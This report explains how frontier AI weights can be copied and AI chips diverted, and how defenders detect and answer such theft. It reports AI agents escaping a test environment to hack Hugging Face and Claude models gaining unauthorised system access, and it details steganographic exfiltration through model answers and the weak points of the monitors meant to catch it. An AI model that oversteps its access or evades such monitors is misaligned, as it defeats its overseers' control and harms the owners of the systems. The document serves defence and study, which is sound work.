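# Detecting and Responding to Covert Theft of Frontier AI Weights and Compute

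## What can be stolen or hidden, and by whom

Covert acquisition of frontier AI means obtaining one of the world's most capable AI models, or the means to build one, without the knowledge of the people entitled to object. A government, company or criminal group can copy a finished model from its developer, gather restricted chips through buyers who hide the real destination, or train a model in a data centre hidden from a regulator or treaty partner. In each case, defenders must notice the acquisition, confirm it, decide how to respond, and act while it can still make a difference.

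### Weights, chips and imitation

A modern AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through billions of multiplications and additions. The learned numbers in that arithmetic are its weights, and a thief would copy the file that contains them. The developer starts with random values, and a training program adjusts them little by little over an enormous quantity of text and other data until the outputs are good. Compute is the specialised chips that do this arithmetic, and the time on them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses "frontier model" for a model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones at the time of its development, so the label keeps shifting to newer models.

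Almost all of the expense of a model is in training it to find the weights, and anyone who already holds the weights avoids that expense. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the work behind GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one chip running for a year). The same study estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures are several model generations old, but the point depends only on the large gap between the cost of training and the cost of running a model. A thief would still need some chips to run the model, and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer that from the weights themselves. The thief would also escape any monitoring and restrictions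 the developer had put around the model.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The developer's service keeps running and customers notice nothing, so a defender has to look for the copying itself. RAND describes frontier weights as reaching terabytes, which is large enough to make copying easier to monitor but small enough to fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Nobody can take a stolen copy back, and its holder can make many more that the owner has no way of counting.

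Chips have to be shipped, housed and powered, and officials who find them can seize them. A smuggler also needs many of them. If GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, then training a similar model within a year takes thousands of chips running continuously, which the smuggler has to collect over many shipments. This gives defenders more time, but only until the training run ends, because the resulting weights are a file that anyone can copy.

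A company that distils a rival's model sends it large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, without ever accessing the weights. It still needs its own chips and engineers, and it ends up with only a partial imitation. Its questions all pass through the owner's service, where the owner can count them and close the account. RAND nevertheless lists distillation among the routes to a model's weights, because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. Distillation also matters politically, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese AI to capabilities extracted from American models.

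Know-how can leak too. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights give the thief a capability they can deploy immediately, while a stolen training method is useless without chips, data and engineers. But a thief who has these can apply the method to successive generations of models. A method can also leak in conversation, which measuring network traffic won't detect.

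### Who might take them

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by what they can bring to a single operation. The descriptions below are shortened from the wording that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget, up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
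| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with less skill and more access | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
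| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The most cyber-capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so developers should not treat them as rare. The OC scale also assumes that the attacking state is foreign. RAND warns that defense is significantly harder for companies whose own country's intelligence services have a history of such operations at home.

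Most of the public cases involve employees, or outsiders with modest resources. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes several. In January a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee who had been arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. In July three researchers at a security firm, Hacktron AI, used a model made by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to break into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees, and then reached the company's main code repository. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights, so these cases concern know-how, or access close to it. Still, three people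 with a commercial AI model got that far, which is a reason to suspect that the head-counts in RAND's 2024 classes are already too high.

RAND's scheme puts companies that engage in industrial espionage in the same class as criminal syndicates. Public accounts mostly describe companies distilling models, which means training their own models on another model's outputs.

The table has no row for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and also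 broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

An agent like this starts in nearly the same position as an insider. It needs no bribe or accomplice, and it might reach sensitive files while doing an unrelated task. RAND's measures of people, months and dollars describe such an agent poorly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a less conspicuous version of the problem, in which an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code can show employees material they have no authority to see.

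### RAND's five levels, and where the companies stand

Each class of attacker has a matching level of protection. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart OC1 attackers, one at SL2 can likely thwart most OC2 attempts, and so on. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND developed the levels from interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories, which range from software flaws through bribery to armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks.

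The security levels differ in what the developer trusts. At SL2, the developer gathers the weights onto a limited number of monitored servers but does not plan for a disloyal employee. SL3 plans for one by letting staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, hardware rather than software enforces the critical protections, including a cap on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the weights on a network cut off from the outside world, except where the live service needs them. Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one open route.

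RAND defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities with one-way data links. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

The experts also disagreed most about the upper half of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the benchmarks are not a compliance standard. Placing a company at "level 3" is a judgement on which competent assessors might differ.

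On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported an assessment that places the two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below level 3. The sourcing is thin for such a serious claim. In its summary of the story, Reuters attributes the assessment to two people familiar with the matter, and says that it could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. Neither Reuters nor Gupta, in a fuller summary in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, identifies who made the assessment.

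The broad claim looks sound, although the exact security level rests on two anonymous sources. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both developers' security, told the newspaper on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Gupta, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and it did not believe that any leading developer had reached the required level.

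A system fully at SL3 can likely stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, but there is no such assurance for a system just below it, so Gupta's remark that current protections can deter cybercriminals may be generous. The difference hardly matters against states, because SL3 is a defence against ten people with $1 million, and an OC5 operation has 1,000 people and $1 billion. Rosen said that closing the gap would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task needs continued cooperation with governments.

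### Few known thefts

Few thefts are known, even though the defences appear this weak. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model around January 2024. Both leaks became known because copies circulated openly, which a thief who wanted sole use of the model would have avoided.

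Congress does not seem to know much more. In late September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. Alper reports the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, and notes that few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported numerous cases of distillation. Khanna wrote that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead with a click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately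 respond. Khanna's need to ask by letter suggests that he was not getting the figures through any routine channel.

How much the short list should reassure anyone depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Let *d* be the chance that a theft, having happened, would be public knowledge by now. Hearing nothing then multiplies the odds of a theft by 1 − *d*. If someone starts out thinking a theft 20 per cent likely, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent if *d* is 0.9, but only to about 18 per cent if *d* is 0.1. The numbers are illustrative, but a theft by a vandal who posts the file online belongs near the first case, and a theft by an intelligence service near the second.

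RAND's interviews support a low *d* for states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and RAND adds that most intruders of this calibre persist for years before anyone discovers them. Counting only detected operations would therefore underestimate the danger, especially from the most important attackers.

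The scale of distillation, however, suggests that the distillers do not have their rivals' weights, since a company that had them would have much less reason to keep distilling. It shows little about whether an intelligence service has taken a copy and kept it to itself.

### The test for a response

If developers cannot yet count on keeping a determined state out, a good deal depends on what happens after it gets in. A response succeeds only if

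**detection time + confirmation time + decision time + action time < completion time.**

The left-hand side is the response time. Completion time runs from the start of the covert acquisition until stopping it would no longer prevent the harm.

Suppose a thief starts cutting the lock of a bicycle outside a café, and the lock will last four minutes. The owner notices after two minutes. She takes half a minute to be sure the bicycle is hers, half a minute to decide whether to intervene, and half a minute to get outside. She gets there after three and a half minutes and keeps the bicycle. If she calls the police instead and they need ten minutes to arrive, she loses it, however quickly she noticed. With a lock that lasted fifteen minutes, she would have kept it either way.

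Delays at each stage of the response add up, so a fast stage can't make up for another that is slow enough. Slowing the thief can help as much as speeding up the response. The time available also depends on what is stolen. Diverted chips may still be worth recovering later, at least until somebody has trained a model on them. For weights, it is too late to prevent the loss once a usable copy is out of the defender's reach.

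Response time should be measured from when a theft begins, not from when the developer learns of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised use of its models, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the way in had been open for several weeks. Nobody took weights, and this kind of misuse ends when the access ends, so even a late response was useful. If the contractors had been copying a file, the response time would have been those several weeks plus 90 minutes.

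## Detecting the copying of model weights

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a developer can detect the theft only by seeing who accesses the file or by seeing its contents leave. An inventory of copies, restricted access, logs and decoy files help the developer see who accesses it. Egress limits slow a theft by capping how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. All of these measures make researchers' work somewhat slower or less convenient.

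### Who can reach the file

A model in use exists in many copies, including training snapshots, backups and a copy in every data centre that serves customers. An inventory lists each copy's location and the person responsible for it. Security staff can compare this list with what is on the company's disks to find unregistered copies, which may be a thief's or left over from an experiment. The comparison finds such copies only when staff next run it, and it cannot find a copy that has already left the company. Keys need the same care as copies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that anyone holding an encrypted backup needs only a small key to open it. The inventory also means paperwork for researchers, who make new versions all the time, and hurried experimental copies are the most likely to go unregistered.

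A developer can also reduce the number of access paths, so that staff and programs reach the weights only through one or two monitored services. Any request that arrives another way is then suspicious. This does not help against someone who misuses a permitted path, and at least one such path must exist because the servers that answer customers have to load the model. The control affects researchers more than most staff, because they can no longer open a model on their own machines to find out why it gives odd answers, and can use only the tools the monitored service offers.

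With two-person approval, nobody can export the weights alone. A disloyal employee, or a hacker with one employee's password, needs approval from a colleague, who may question the request. The rule can fail if two employees collude or if the approver stops reading the requests. A colleague may also help without knowing the purpose. In the Google case, HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that the engineer got another employee to scan his badge at the office door while he was working in China. The rule works best for rare actions, such as moving a whole model. Requiring approval more often would delay urgent work, such as fixing a crashed training run, and people who approve many requests a day will probably stop checking them carefully.

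Access logs record which account opened which file, when, and how much it read. A program can compare the entries with an account's usual behaviour and raise an alarm if the account suddenly reads a terabyte. Logs are much less effective against an authorised person who copies a little at a time. Prosecutors alleged that the Google engineer uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his own account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to HuffPost, Google noticed when he transferred a batch of files while he was in China, which was at least a year after the uploads began. Those files were documents. Copying frontier weights should be easier to notice because they are much larger, unless the thief uses a server that already reads the whole model every day. The main burden on researchers is having to explain unusual but innocent work to the security team.

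A decoy is a file, folder or password that looks valuable but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who opens or uses it sets off an alarm. Decoys are good at catching people who browse. If ten of a hundred folders are decoys, an intruder who opens ten at random has about a two in three chance of hitting at least one. An engineer who knows where the model is will open none of them, and neither will an attacker who has taken over a server that holds the real weights. Decoys disrupt researchers' work very little. The main nuisance is false alarms from backup programs and AI coding agents, which open files without anyone deciding to look at them.

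### What developers say they have in place

Developers' public statements give little detail. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company uses egress limits, citing its May 2025 announcement of stricter protections. They do not give the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set out a plan for its research systems. The plan covers network and access protections across all of research, "confined execution" (running programs where they can reach little else), regular automated security testing, and better monitoring and alerts. OpenAI also concludes that the controls which prevent, detect and mitigate an attack should be independent of one another, so that defeating one does not defeat the others. This work is still in progress, and the plan is better evidence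 of the weaknesses OpenAI found in its own security than of how the weights are protected today.

OpenAI has also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that it had not done so before. The Indian Express reports that employees often modified the environments used to stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems.

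### How long a copy takes to leave

Mistral, a French developer, says its Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters, or individual weights. If each weight is stored in one byte (eight bits), the file is about 1.05 terabytes. The time needed to copy it is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave.

| Rate at which data leaves | At 8 bits per parameter (1.05 TB) | At 1.15 bits (151 GB) | At 0.1 bits (13 GB) |
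|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 10 megabytes a second | 29 hours | 4 hours | 22 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 42 hours | 3.6 hours |

The two right-hand columns show what compression would change. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, and it lost 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam. Existing compression methods keep a model quick to run, but a thief doesn't need that speed and can use time and computing power to repair the copy afterwards. The repair took further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than chance, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed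 file.

Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression because the original used 16 bits per parameter. Compared with a model already stored at one byte per parameter, the saving is about sevenfold. The result may also not carry over fully to larger models. Their compressed version of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 1.52 bits per parameter and with much less repair training, scored 48.5 per cent on the exam. This was better than the 34 per cent scored by a leading existing method, but it does not prove that the compressed model is a near-perfect copy.

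The 0.1-bit column is an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues closely approximated the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at that size and inferred that 160-fold compression may be possible, but they did not show that a model compressed that much still works. A cautious defender should plan on the middle column and keep the last one in mind.

Faster copying also gives defenders fewer chances to notice the theft. In Brown and colleagues' model, the defender has a fixed probability *p* of detecting the thief each day, so a copy that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5 per cent, the defender has a 46 per cent chance of catching a 12-day copy in progress, but only about a 9 per cent chance if compression cuts the time to 42 hours. Brown and colleagues also recommend forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help an owner recognise a stolen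 copy. These are cheap but useful only after the theft.

Parallel channels divide the time in the same way. If each server may send 1 megabyte a second and a thief controls 100 of them, the 12 days become about 3 hours. The developer therefore has to cap the total that leaves the protected system, not just what each server sends. Even that cap covers only the network, so it would not stop somebody from walking out with a hard drive.

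A tight cap is hard to impose because the service has to send out its answers. A company whose customers receive a terabyte of answers a day sends almost 12 megabytes a second on average, so a cap of 1 megabyte a second would block most of those answers. The cap would also keep researchers from moving a model between data centres unless they had an exemption, and every exemption is another path to guard.

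Making the answers smaller would allow a tighter cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3 per cent of their original size by having the model rewrite them more briefly and then compressing the result. A terabyte of answers a day would then fit under a cap of roughly 0.35 megabytes a second, and an uncompressed copy of Large 4 would take 35 days to send out.

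They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected system writes the answer and can ask a large model inside only ten yes-or-no questions. The small model then solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had previously got wrong and a larger model had got right. But when it answered the questions itself, it did nearly as well on several of the tests and better on two. Much of the gain seems to come from the small model checking its own work, so the rewriting method is the safer basis for a cap.

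### Data hidden in ordinary answers

Whatever the cap on outgoing data, the model's answers must still leave the server, and an attacker could hide the weights inside them. Rinberg and colleagues studied this threat in a 2025 paper. They assume that the attacker has already taken over the server that runs the model and has an accomplice outside who poses as a customer. The accomplice asks questions and gets answers that look normal.

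An answer can carry hidden data because a language model has more than one reasonable way to reply. For each token it writes, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "the weather today is", the words "sunny", "warm" and "lovely" might all be reasonable. An attacker who controls the picking can use the choice of word to encode part of the stolen file, and the sentence will still read naturally. Hiding data in innocent-looking material like this is called steganography. Filters that look for strings of digits or improbable text catch only clumsy attempts.

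Rinberg and colleagues set the problem up as a game:

1. The attacker's two halves, one on the server and one outside, agree on a plan.
2. The game draws *n* random bits, which stand for the weights, and a seed, a starting number from which a program generates all the random picks.
3. The half on the server sees the bits and the seed, and writes an answer.
4. A "warden" sees the answer and the seed. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
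5. Otherwise the half outside reads the answer and tries to recover the bits. The attacker wins only by getting all of them right.

The outside half also knows the seed in the standard version, but not in a restricted version. A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α, and if no attacker's probability of winning exceeds 2^−*n*, the chance of guessing every bit, by more than ε. To avoid being flagged, an attacker can send only answers that the warden would accept. If there are *S* of those, choosing among them conveys at most log₂ *S* bits, whatever code the attacker uses, so the warden should keep *S* small.

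The check works by re-running the model. The same seed always produces the same random choices of tokens, so an honest server given the same question and seed should write the same answer. The developer logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. An attacker who hides data in the answers has to depart from the choices the seed dictates, and the verification server detects the mismatches. It processes each logged answer in a single pass, checking each token given the ones before it. If it generated the answer again instead, one different token could change everything after it. Checking in a single pass also uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating does.

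If 1 per cent of a service's answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least a hundred. These samples are small compared with the service's total output. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes a message, sends 500 million messages a day.

Honest servers don't reproduce their answers perfectly, however. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many other customers the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. About 95 per cent of the points in the answers had only one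 continuation, and most of the rest had two. When they ran a smaller model on their own machines, the share with only one continuation rose to 99.8 per cent.

Ordinary rounding can cause mismatches even on honest servers, so the warden estimates how likely it is that rounding led to the token it sees, and flags the token only if that likelihood falls below a threshold. The estimate is imperfect, and on the largest model tested, about 0.1 per cent of honestly picked tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check for tokens that fail the likelihood test. A token among the model's top eight choices counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits, while one outside the top eight counts as "dangerous".

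The tests covered four open models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen, with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an attacker who stayed below the detection threshold could send out less than 0.5 per cent of the data that the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

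The false-alarm rate is harder to pin down, because it is below 10⁻² (1 per cent) in the abstract but 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. Both are rates per token, so in a 500-token answer the higher figure means five false flags on average, and the lower one means a false flag in about one answer in twenty. No security team can investigate every flag at either rate, so it has to add up the scores over a user, a machine or a week. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of grouping to the developer, since nobody knows in advance how an attacker will spread the data.

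The 200-day estimate also assumes that the thief must move the whole terabyte, but real weights can be compressed, unlike the random bits in the game. Sevenfold compression would cut the time to about a month, and the 0.1-bit extrapolation would cut it to two and a half days. A real attacker would probably manage less than 0.5 per cent, which is the limit with a perfect code, and so would take longer. However, testing with ordinary prompts may make the defence look stronger than it is, because Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much capacity an attacker could gain by choosing prompts for the purpose.

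The guarantee rests on several assumptions about trust:

- The verification server must be honest, although the attacker has already broken into a similar machine. Rinberg and colleagues suggest separate hardware, simple code, and perhaps several verifiers run by independent teams.
- The logs must be complete, and nobody must be able to alter them unnoticed. An answer that leaves without an entry in the log escapes the check altogether.
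- The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will sample.
- The verification server must not leak either. It holds yet another copy of the weights, but it needs to send out little beyond its verdicts, so a very tight egress limit will do.
- The attacker must not control the seed. The main text lets an outside attacker choose it, whereas the appendix warns that the guarantee weakens sharply if anyone can influence it. A developer would be wise to follow the appendix.

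The scheme also assumes that the attacker has no side channel, meaning a way to send information other than in the text itself, such as through its timing. It does not cover employees' laptops, backups or stolen disks. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft the text, which can leave an attacker more choices. Still, this is the most precise account so far of how much an attacker on a model's own server could take unnoticed, and the overhead is moderate. The scheme can also help researchers find bugs, since a bug may be why a server departs from its expected answers.

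### Insiders

None of these methods would have found the recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team sweeping for surveillance equipment found it on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators think it had been there since about 28 September.

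The room had no camera at the time. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that other cameras had filmed an OpenAI engineer near it half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to enter. The company left the suspect free and put a camera in the room. On 5 October, prosecutors say, it filmed him checking behind the television, and later that day security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. OpenAI reduced his access in steps, then suspended it, and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

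He faces a charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The allegations were unproven in mid-October, and the authorities had not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. The Indian Express later reported, citing a court filing, that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

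Detection took only two days, but it came from a physical search. The engineer had also allegedly used a company tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and executives' meetings with Saudi ministers. These lookups left records that investigators could use once they had a suspect. No public information suggests that the lookups set off an alarm beforehand, and an alarm that caught them would probably also have flagged employees who were just booking meetings.

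Former employees told Reuters the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Their main complaint was about how much any one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Outsiders might once have got lost in such a dense repository, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

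OpenAI's research notes on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat program, raised similar worries, though OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. In 2023 an outside hacker stole details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which supports the concern that too many employees could see sensitive work. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members.

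Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI later gave up some velocity when it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to one of Reuters' sources.

### Two break-ins by outside testers

The other recent evidence comes from security companies that broke into a developer's systems and told the developer. In July, researchers at Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's systems in less than 72 hours. According to their blog post, as recounted in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), they started from a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum and reached the code repository through an employee's account that was connected to OpenAI's coding assistant.

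They opened one harmless proposed code change to prove that they could, then stopped. The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack* reports that they say they did not read the source code, and that OpenAI noted only "limited reads" of information about the repository. The test fell under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company paid them $6,500, fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected logins.

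The account of the October break-in at Anthropic comes from the intruder, a start-up called Cathedral, whose report The Washington Post saw. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, but that its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

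Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-driven cybersecurity and gains from an alarming report. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing everything it did. Alex Stamos, a former director of Stanford's internet observatory who reviewed the findings for the Post, thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

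Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That was too late to protect salaries and chat messages, which, as Infobae points out, the agents had already read. How much of a model's weights a thief could copy before a same-day cutoff would depend on the cap on transfer speed. In 24 hours, a thief could take about 8 per cent of an uncompressed Large 4 under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, and about 80 per cent under a cap of 10 megabytes a second.

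As far as anyone has reported, neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reached model weights, and Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach its source code or customers' conversations with Claude either. Infobae takes this as a sign that the protections around the models worked. That reading is generous, because Hacktron stopped by choice, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and neither claims to have tested those protections.

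## Tracing diverted AI chips

Unlike a copied file, a diverted chip is missing from where it should be. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A company applying for an export licence tells the Commerce Department where the chips will go and who will use them, and diversion makes one of those statements false. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, can check these statements at several points between the sale and when the chips go into use.

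### From the licence to the server hall

Before a sale, BIS or the seller can check whether the buyer could plausibly use what it has ordered. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research organisation Epoch AI, quotes an indictment alleging that one large buyer had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. Comparing the orders with the buyer's floor space and electricity supply might have revealed this. Ownership records can also show who is behind a buyer. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) examined the company structure behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. But a genuine cloud company can pass both checks and still transfer its chips to others afterwards.

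Oddities in customs records can help investigators trace diverted chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found high-value shipments with no declared weight, insurance or freight cost. It also found a company that traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before American rules tightened. These are good reasons to inspect a shipment, but customs records reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS could count only shipments whose records named the chips, and it traced $13.4 million of chips through South-East Asia and India this way, while a single court case concerns billions.

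After chips are delivered, officials or the manufacturer can visit the site and count them. The count is most useful when compared with import records. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of roughly 50,000 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove diversion, since some of the chips may have been in storage or in transit.

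Warehouse staff and accountants may know things that no record shows, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to come forward. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, but the House had yet to pass it. According to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), informants would get 10 to 30 per cent of any fines resulting from their tips, and BIS would have to open a formal investigation into any credible report within 60 days. The bill provides no new money apart from the fines, so the already stretched bureau would have to find the investigators.

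Diverted chips that reach China are often offered for sale there, because selling them is legal under Chinese law. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of more than 70 distributors selling them in 2024. The chips have already arrived by the time they are offered for sale, so this evidence is more useful for estimating how many are diverted than for stopping shipments.

Chips in use sometimes leave traces too. In October 2026 Lava, a security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's recent B300 processors at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet. The Vanguard's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) includes Lava's caveats that an internet address can mislead about location and that the find does not establish a violation. A month later a group called UnemploymentLabs reported that the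 weights of six Chinese models match Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which needs a licence for export to China. The group recreated the random numbers from which training starts, whose pattern depends on the chip's number of cores. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) points out that the match does not show where the chips were, and that renting them abroad did not appear to be illegal. Investigators can use these methods only when an operator leaves a monitoring page open or a developer publishes a model's weights.

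### How many chips are missing

In the most thorough public estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and similar to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

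Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted AI chips in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions. It acknowledges that this raises the combined median and narrows the range.

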